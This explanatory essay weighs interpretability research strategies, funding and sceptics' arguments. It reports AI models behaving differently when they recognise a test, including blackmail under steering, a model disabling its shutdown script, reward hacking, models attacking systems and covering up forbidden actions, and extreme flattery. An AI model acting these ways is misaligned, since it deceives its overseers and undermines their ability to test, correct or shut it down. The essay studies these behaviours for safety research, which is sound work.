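Most of the team's goals concern future models, which nobody can study yet. The team therefore pairs each distant goal, which it calls a North Star, with a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

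Their main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Before that, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The reasoning from the goal to the proxy task goes like this:

1. Developers will need to find out how well aligned future models are.
2. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them.
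3. The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves well because it recognises a test, and suppress that recognition.

The best method was steering with a direction from just two prompts, which differed in whether the situation looked like a test. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. The researchers' understanding of how the model recognised tests was very incomplete, but it was enough for this purpose.

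Researchers should not try to maximise the 8 per cent figure, because they could raise it simply by damaging the model. Nanda and his colleagues say the main difficulty is checking that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, rather than from a side effect. Researchers should therefore aim only to suppress that recognition, and measure the misalignment rate without trying to influence it. They must still choose a steering direction, and several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail in the test scenario. A researcher who picked a direction because it produced more blackmail would partly be choosing the result.

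Proxy tasks can also mislead if researchers optimise for them too hard. A lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions yet miss all strategic deception. Google DeepMind's team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without making progress towards the goal.

A proxy task can test understanding too. In one project the team supervised, researchers studied what a language model learns from training to reason at length. They found that the trained model differed from the original mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it reconsiders a step. This suggested that the original could already reconsider its steps but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they let the original model write the text and used the trained model only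 to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

### Trying the simplest method first

The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism. Researchers should start with simple methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing, and develop more complicated ones only when those fail.

The researchers followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems when it received a message that its computer would shut down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought showed that what looked like self-preservation was confusion, because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the researchers added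 that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining any activations.

The changed prompt was an important part of the evidence because it tested the explanation without relying on the model's account of itself. Reading the reasoning alone would have provided weaker evidence, and will provide even less if models write less of it down. A method that takes little effort can also fail without anyone noticing. If a model gave a plausible but false reason for its behaviour and then behaved well because it suspected a test, researchers who followed this rule might see no need to look inside it.

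### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse models, defended the older aim that December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was speaking for himself, not necessarily for his team.

His first argument compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add print statements, lines of code that display a chosen value each time the program runs. Each run gives a little information, and only about values the programmer thought to display. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect all its variables, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making. Suppose ten assumptions about a program could each be wrong. Checking them one at a time takes ten print statements, and the programmer has to think of all ten, while one pause in a debugger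 might expose every mistake.

Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging with print statements. He thinks understanding the model's mechanisms would help most when its behaviour fits several explanations, as it does when a model may be scheming. But the comparison makes understanding those mechanisms sound easier than it is. A debugger is useful because programmers have already named the variables. A model's activations have no such labels, so most of the work is finding out what they represent.

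His second argument is that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so knowledge that applies beyond those models is especially valuable. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software someone fixed by switching settings until it ran again. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working. People who know why a method works have a better idea of which changes would break it, and may get a warning before it fails.

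The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows what such a warning could look like. Suppose researchers knew that the model recognised tests through one mechanism, which their steering blocked. They could check whether the next model used the same mechanism. If it had developed another, they would know not to trust a low rate of misbehaviour under steering. Without knowing the mechanism, they could not easily tell whether a low rate meant that the new model behaved better or that the steering had stopped working.

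A commenter on Gao's post adds that using a narrow tool to correct models makes the tool less reliable. Amodei saw the same danger in training on the results of a scan. The commenter thinks full understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of a problem.

Gao also argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. Researchers can simulate activations from explanations, as Goodfire later did for single neurons, or test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which changes everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and others can devise, so he recommends weaker measures for now and stronger ones as methods improve. Gao sees those zeros as proof that the field still has demanding targets, but they also show how far it is from full understanding.

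As evidence of progress, he compares his team's results with a well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads (the separate units of the attention part) with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total, and it left out the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He hopes better measures could lead to a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and that studying it would teach researchers how to build a readable GPT-2.

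Another commenter questions whether full understanding is possible, because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. The commenter asks why Gao doesn't call his aim pragmatic if he would accept answers that are merely more reliable than those of other methods. Yet this commenter wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems, so the disagreement is more about what to call the goal than about what to fund.

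### What comparisons with simple methods reward

Google DeepMind's standard has a possible drawback. If every project has to beat black-box methods on a safety task, the projects that survive will be those with the most effective interventions, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. A method can change a model's behaviour without explaining it, and one that does explain it may be no better than a simple method at changing it. Research on internals also takes extra work and computing power that black-box methods don't need.

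Suppose one project discovers how a model recognises tests, but its best intervention works no better than rewriting the prompt. A second project finds a steering direction that works better, though nobody knows why. A comparison of the interventions would favour the second project, but only the first could provide the kind of warning Gao wants. If funders repeatedly chose projects this way, the field would end up with many interventions but few explanations of how models work.

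Nanda and his colleagues can partly answer this objection. They accept tasks that test understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will alter its behaviour. When a project's contribution is an explanation, they care more about whether its predictions come true than whether it beats a simpler method. The objection is therefore strongest against a funder who looks only at interventions.

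Their standard also favours quick results, and in open-ended exploration the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Lindsey, by contrast, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way, according to the same post. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. The researchers worked without a precise goal for a month or two before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Only then could they ask a testable question, such as whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. Nanda and his colleagues think Lindsey's team can work more loosely because it gets early access to new models and has good judgement about what to pursue, but they don't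 think most other researchers are in that position.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic announced a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

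One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for its current safety work. Its developers want to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how further training will affect a model's alignment. A related reason is that monitoring outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes methods that read activations more urgent.

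The team has also put a lot of work into investigating incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the public needs a clear explanation of why. That explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act. Interpretability is well suited to answering these questions, many of which don't require a full understanding of the model.

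These reasons show that narrower work has become more valuable, but not that full decomposition is impossible. The team's agenda still includes basic research on how models think and generalise, though part of it now describes models at different levels of abstraction instead of breaking them into small parts. With the Jacobian lens, for example, researchers can see that a model is using the concept of a spider without tracing every circuit involved.

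Anthropic was still publishing work on decomposition in August 2026. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study a problem that would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. All features share the residual stream, so unrelated features can appear connected. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. If one feature writes along one direction and a later feature reads along another, a diagram would show a connection of −0.5 between them, even if no text ever activated both. Turner and colleagues measured how much such connections affect the model's output and whether they help its predictions. If researchers could identify and remove the misleading ones, they might recover a simpler model that shows only the circuits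 that matter.

### Goodfire's case for mapping whole networks

While Anthropic was moving away from full decomposition, Nick Cammarata and others at Goodfire argued from their work on single neurons that it might be easier than people thought. Cammarata thinks interpretability might be much more tractable than people have assumed, "possibly in the near term", in words quoted by Hyperdimensional. If he is right, short timelines are a weaker reason to give up on full understanding, especially if AI agents do much of the work. But his findings so far don't show how thousands of neurons combine.

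Goodfire also builds tools for particular problems. In September 2026, four weeks before Cammarata's essay, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes that detect reward hacking in real time. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The probes detect a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating. This approach is close to what Google DeepMind's team recommends, and it doesn't require a map of the network.

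### What the choice depends on

The disagreement comes down largely to three assumptions:

| Assumption | Favours tools for particular problems if | Favours full understanding if |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before AGI | Only a few years remain | There are ten years or more, or AI agents can do most of the work |
| What carries over to new models | Methods carry over, but explanations of particular models don't | Mechanisms recur, so old explanations remain useful |
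| Whether partial understanding accumulates | Separate findings stay separate | Each explanation makes the next one easier |

Nanda and his colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years. They focus especially on the possibility of AGI in two to five years, because they think those scenarios are the most important to influence. They would favour tight feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, since they expect it to speed up long-term progress too. Anthropic's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, almost exactly the period in which Amodei, writing in June 2026, forecast powerful AI. If he is right, a complete account of frontier models would probably come too late.

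Both sides expect something to carry over to future models. Nanda and his colleagues think studies of current models mostly show which methods work. For instance, researchers can repeat the steering procedure on a new model even if the old direction is useless there. Gao expects explanations to carry over too. His team's weight-sparse models provide some support, though only from one simple task: knowing how one of these models counts brackets let the team predict a mistake that ordinary models also make. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on companies' models with unpublished architectures. testingthewaters still expects some of the work to transfer, perhaps until developers adopt fully recurrent architectures, which repeatedly feed a model's internal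 state back into it.

The evidence on whether partial understanding accumulates depends on what the understanding is for. A small amount was enough to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. But the Alignment Research Center found formulas for nearly a third of the neurons in a tiny network and still could not use them to predict the network's accuracy efficiently. Cammarata's comparison with a crossword may therefore apply only once researchers understand much more of a network.

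Some invented numbers show how the assumptions interact. Suppose that one team builds tools and adds 1 unit of useful knowledge a year, but half of its accumulated knowledge becomes useless each year as models change. Another team studies mechanisms and adds only half a unit a year, but loses just a tenth of what it has. If a team adds a units a year and keeps a share r of its knowledge from one year to the next, then after n years it has

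a(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

After three years, the tool builders have 1.75 units and the team studying mechanisms has 1.36. The mechanisms team passes the tool builders in the fifth year, and after ten years it has 3.26 units to their 2.00. But if its knowledge were useless until it had 4 units, the team would contribute nothing until the sixteenth year. If it also lost half its knowledge each year, it would never catch up.

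Nobody has measured r for either kind of work. Developers could do so by applying explanations and tools from one model, unchanged, to its successor and recording how many of the explanations still made correct predictions and how many of the tools still worked.

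## How much to invest, compared with other safety work

Interpretability competes with other safety work for researchers, computing power and access to models. Amodei's fifth premise is that more effort and time now could help us understand models before powerful AI arrives. To test this, one would want to know how much is invested in interpretability today and how much sooner results would come with more investment, but both figures are hard to get.

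### What goes into the field now

The most useful staffing estimate comes from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which puts 30 to 60 full-time equivalents on research that applies simple tools, such as probes and steering, to particular safety problems. The figure excludes people who try to reverse-engineer whole models. Transformer's estimate implies that about 600 people worked on catastrophic AI risks as a whole in 2025. If the two counts used similar definitions, this research would make up 5 to 10 per cent of the total.

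Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not seem to have published budgets for their interpretability teams. The closest figure is OpenAI's promise to devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety, which set no share for interpretability. Sam Altman repeated the promise in 2024, after Jan Leike had left OpenAI and claimed that the company was not keeping it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

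Start-ups reveal more because they announce their funding. In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives a different sum. Goodfire plans to spend the money on research, its product, and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. If all of it went to safety, and one researcher with computing power cost $1 million a year, it would pay for 50 people for three years. That would roughly double the staff in the 2025 estimate.

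OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Altman and others had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A second article in The Information said Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the report. By comparison, Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The talks show that the incidents raised demand for interpretability, but the purchase money would have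 gone to Goodfire's shareholders and wouldn't necessarily have led to more researchers being hired.

OpenAI signed a working agreement with Goodfire instead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which also test AI systems, signed similar agreements. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI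 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but agrees that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Money can't replace this kind of access, because even a university with a large grant can't examine a frontier model's training unless the developer allows it.

### Whether more effort would change the order

An earlier example put powerful AI two years away and a reliable scan of a model's internals five years away. To finish the scan first, researchers would have to cut five years to two. How much extra effort that takes depends on how well research speeds up when more people do it. A simple way to express this is

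T = 5 / m^α

where T is the number of years until the scan is ready, m is effort as a multiple of today's, and α measures how much extra effort helps. If α is 1, doubling the effort halves the time. If α is 0.5, doubling it saves 29 per cent of the time, and if α is 0.3, only 19 per cent. Research usually has a low α, because some steps have to wait for others and new people repeat what others are already doing.

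The table gives the effort needed for the scan to arrive at the same time as powerful AI.

| | Powerful AI in 2 years | Powerful AI in 3 years | Powerful AI in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 2.5 times today's | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| α = 0.5 | 6.3 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| α = 0.3 | 21 times | 5.5 times | 2.1 times |

Nobody has measured α for interpretability, and the field's history is mixed evidence. Several teams worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for years, yet on some practical tasks SAEs did no better than a linear probe or a steering direction derived from two prompts. Having more people work on the same idea might have changed little. By contrast, Anthropic soon began using natural language autoencoders in its audits. If progress depends mainly on finding the right method, funding many different approaches would help more than expanding the most popular one.

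The table also shows that slowing frontier development would help interpretability, as funding does. With α at 0.3, a one-year delay cuts the required effort from 21 times today's to 5.5 times. Hiring enough people would still be very ambitious, but no longer hopeless. A delay also gives governments and all other safety research more time. Interpretability would benefit fully only if researchers keep their access to strong models during the delay.

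But a long enough delay would weaken the case for hurrying. If powerful AI were ten years away, a scan that took five years to develop at today's level of effort would be ready first without extra funding. People who expect a long pause therefore have less reason to treat interpretability as urgent, while those who expect a short one have reason to want both the pause and the research.

### What governments have been asked to do

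In 2025, Amodei called for more people to work on interpretability, including academics and neuroscientists, who would find artificial neurons much easier to record than biological ones. He also wanted light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He opposed making scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require. Finally, he wanted export controls on chips to gain a year or two for the research.

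*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, focuses on federal agencies. It first recommends making interpretability a strategic priority in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to align their budget requests with the plan, and Congress could fund grants, prizes and tax credits. The memo also recommends research agreements in which companies and agencies attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use and apply interpretability to the weaknesses they find.

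The third recommendation is that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, by counting a lack of understanding against a system. This would give companies a commercial reason to do the research, but agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that such a ranking is hard to define and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop measures. Until good measures exist, the preference could backfire, because an SAE's score depends heavily on the measure used, and a supplier could choose whichever one made its product look better understood.

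Parts of these proposals became policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also recommended prioritising those subjects in the forthcoming strategic plan, much as the memo did. The Action Plan only made recommendations and had no budget of its own. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. This is close to the disclosure rule Amodei wanted, though it doesn't single out interpretability. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, which moved export policy away from what Amodei had requested.

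Public money is harder to follow, because governments usually fund interpretability as part of something larger. In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research, rather than for understanding AI, while its senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The National Science Foundation and NIST support a university institute for trustworthy AI with $20 million. Its latest small grants went to subjects such as safer drones and public trust (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, with interpretability as one topic among many. There seems to be no published total for public spending on interpretability in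 either country, so we can't tell how far it has risen since Amodei's essay.

### The case against giving it priority

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, which people seldom understand from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind might fill less than a kilobyte, a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they reason, the model could have been far simpler. Shortening the explanation also removes the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

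This is a strong argument against hoping for a short description of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a particular fault. For example, the cause of the language bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 fits in one sentence.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also base their argument on the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns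 "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources to go to mechanistic work.

They would instead work from the top down, using representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is comparing his own programme with a rival. Representation engineering also counts as interpretability in the broad sense, since it works on activations. Some of the more useful results since then fit his preference, including the steering experiments on test awareness, which didn't require tracing a circuit. But those results also make "roughly nonexistent" too harsh a judgment of the field as a whole.

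In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the proposed ways interpretability could make AI safer and concluded that most of interpretability's goals are probably easier to reach by other means. Later evidence supports some of his objections better than others.

| Route to safety or knowledge | Segerie's objection in 2023 | Evidence since |
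|---|---|---|
| Finding deception | Far out of reach, and ordinary prompting would probably find it first | Behaviour exposed the serious incidents of 2026, and internal analysis helped explain some misconduct |
| Predicting new behaviour | Explanations come after someone has noticed the behaviour | A circuit in a small model predicted a mistake that ordinary models also make |
| Listing features and checking for dangerous ones | A feature for guns doesn't make a model dangerous | Two SAEs trained on the same data often find different features |
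| Learning new facts from a model | Almost useless so far | Goodfire reports a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers found inside a biological model |

Segerie preferred to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it without examining activations. He expected that the first human-level systems would need to reason in writing to plan a catastrophe. He put the probability of a set of hypotheses under which such monitoring would work at about 60 per cent, although Fabien Roger, who had proposed them, put it at only 20. The fall in monitorability during 2026 counts against relying on readable reasoning, but not against governance and international coordination, which Segerie also favours and thinks could prevent disaster even if nobody understood the models.

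Segerie also worried about how many newcomers were choosing interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were on interpretability. Another organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. An ARENA organiser replied in the comments on his post that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, so they were a poor guide to what students would do afterwards. The figures are also three years old and cover beginners, so they don't show that experienced researchers were too concentrated in interpretability in 2023, let alone in 2026.

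### Replies from people who would keep investing

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie's way of judging new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that demanding a clear route from research to benefit would have stopped the work. Segerie answered that this defence would protect any research programme. Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund some basic research whose use is unclear, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to pay for 50 people or 500. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

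Segerie had quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic on how hard it is to detect deception from a model's internals. Hubinger replied in the same discussion that he considers the other methods even harder. A low chance of success is no reason to abandon a method if the alternatives are less likely to work. Segerie later wrote that some of his claims were no longer correct and that interpretability looked more feasible, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering, but he stood by the post's priorities. SAEs now look less promising, which weakens part of his reason for the update.

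Chris Potts of Stanford gave the fullest answer to sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He answers the claim that models are too complex to explain by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists aren't discouraged from studying living things, which offer none of these advantages. He answers the claim that engineering can do without theory by noting that structural engineers need models of wind. He also lists improvements that came from studying networks, going back to a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a record-setting image classifier.

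On safety, Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case. When GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations helped. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. The language bug in Opus 4.6, which NLA descriptions helped to trace, now comes close to one. The bug was more a nuisance than a danger, but the same was mostly true of the flattery.

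If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts says he would pay for a huge amount of adversarial testing by people and AI systems, and rely on it in the near term. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Astra often suspected that it was being tested, which suggests that these tests may already have started to fail. That would mean spending some of his long-term money sooner.

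### Findings that also help capability

Potts and Segerie draw opposite conclusions from a shared example, induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Potts says their discovery led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, and counts this as a success for interpretability. Segerie counts improved architectures as a drawback because they help developers build more capable models sooner. He also mentions a technique that makes models run faster and closely resembles the logit lens, an interpretability method.

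Some of this spillover is deliberate. Goodfire sells methods for changing what models learn, and has used them to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, and advised competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it too. Commercial uses attract money that safety alone might not, and a model that hallucinates less is safer in some ways. It is also easier to sell, and the revenue helps fund the next model.

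Whether the scan arrives before powerful AI depends on how far each date moves. If a project brings the scan six months closer and powerful AI one month closer, the gap between them shrinks by five months. If it moves both by three months, the gap stays the same. Sceptics who think interpretability has produced nothing can't also claim that it has greatly sped up capability. Segerie's version of the objection avoids this contradiction by arguing that useful findings will tend to help capability first, because developers can measure gains in capability more easily than gains in safety.

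He also thinks the most useful findings may be too dangerous to publish. That conflicts with Amodei's hope for an effort across the whole scientific community, because academics and independent researchers depend on published work. Developers could share sensitive methods with selected outsiders, as OpenAI is starting to do with its assessors, but the developers would then choose who sees them.

### Essential work and the next researcher

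Interpretability could be essential to safety even if the next person who joins the field would do more good elsewhere. The first claim concerns the value of all the work together, and the second concerns what one more person adds. Suppose that n people in a field produce a value of

V = An / (n + k)

where A is the most the field could ever achieve and k is the number of people it takes to achieve half of that. Take interpretability with A = 140, k = 40 and 100 people, and AI control, which tries to prevent damage even by a model that wants to cause it, with A = 80, k = 80 and 20 people. All these numbers are invented.

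| | Interpretability | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 100 | 16 |
| Average per person | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Added by the next person | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Losing interpretability research would be much worse than losing control research, and interpretability researchers have achieved more per person. But the next researcher would add more than twice as much in control as in interpretability, because fewer people have done the obvious work in control. If a breakthrough method raised A for interpretability to 320, the next researcher would add slightly more there than in control.

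Much of the dispute softens once people say whether they mean the total value of interpretability research or the value of adding one more researcher. Amodei's case for urgency is mostly about the total value. Segerie's complaint about beginners concerns the next researcher, and he says the number working on interpretability should not be zero. Potts wants both kinds of work and differs from other supporters mainly over timing.

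The value of adding one more researcher also depends on who they are. A neuroscientist who joins Anthropic can work on models that outsiders can't see, while a student with a laptop may only add another study of a small open model that many people have already studied. A company usually has to decide whether to move an engineer from capability work to interpretability or to another safety team. Either move would slow capability work a little and so give safety research more time before AGI, which hiring a new graduate would not do.

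### The measurements that would decide it

Comparable figures for staff and computing power would be the easiest to obtain. Disclosure laws could require developers to report how much of each they devote to interpretability, behavioural testing, control and capability. The totals would show how much staff and computing power 5 to 10 times today's effort would require, and whether there are enough trained people to fill the posts.

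Measuring what extra people achieve would take experiments. A developer could give teams of different sizes the kind of blind audit described earlier, with 20 flawed models mixed in among sound ones. Suppose five people with only black-box tools find 8 of the flaws. Adding five more with the same tools raises the total to 10, while adding five who can examine the internals raises it to 12. The interpretability group then contributes twice as much as the extra black-box testers, provided the false alarms are similar. Repeating the test with larger teams would show how quickly returns fall. The result would apply to audits of current models, and a funder would still have to guess how it might change for models that hide their aims better.

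Measuring how much interpretability research spills over into AI capabilities requires a longer record. Developers know which interpretability findings they have used in training more capable models, and could estimate how much computing power each one saved. They have commercial reasons to keep this secret, but they could give the figures to an outside assessor.

The value of a delay is the hardest to measure, because it depends on whether competitors and other countries would slow down too. If one company waits a year while the others catch up, its interpretability researchers may get more time with its models, but that wouldn't delay powerful AI by a year.
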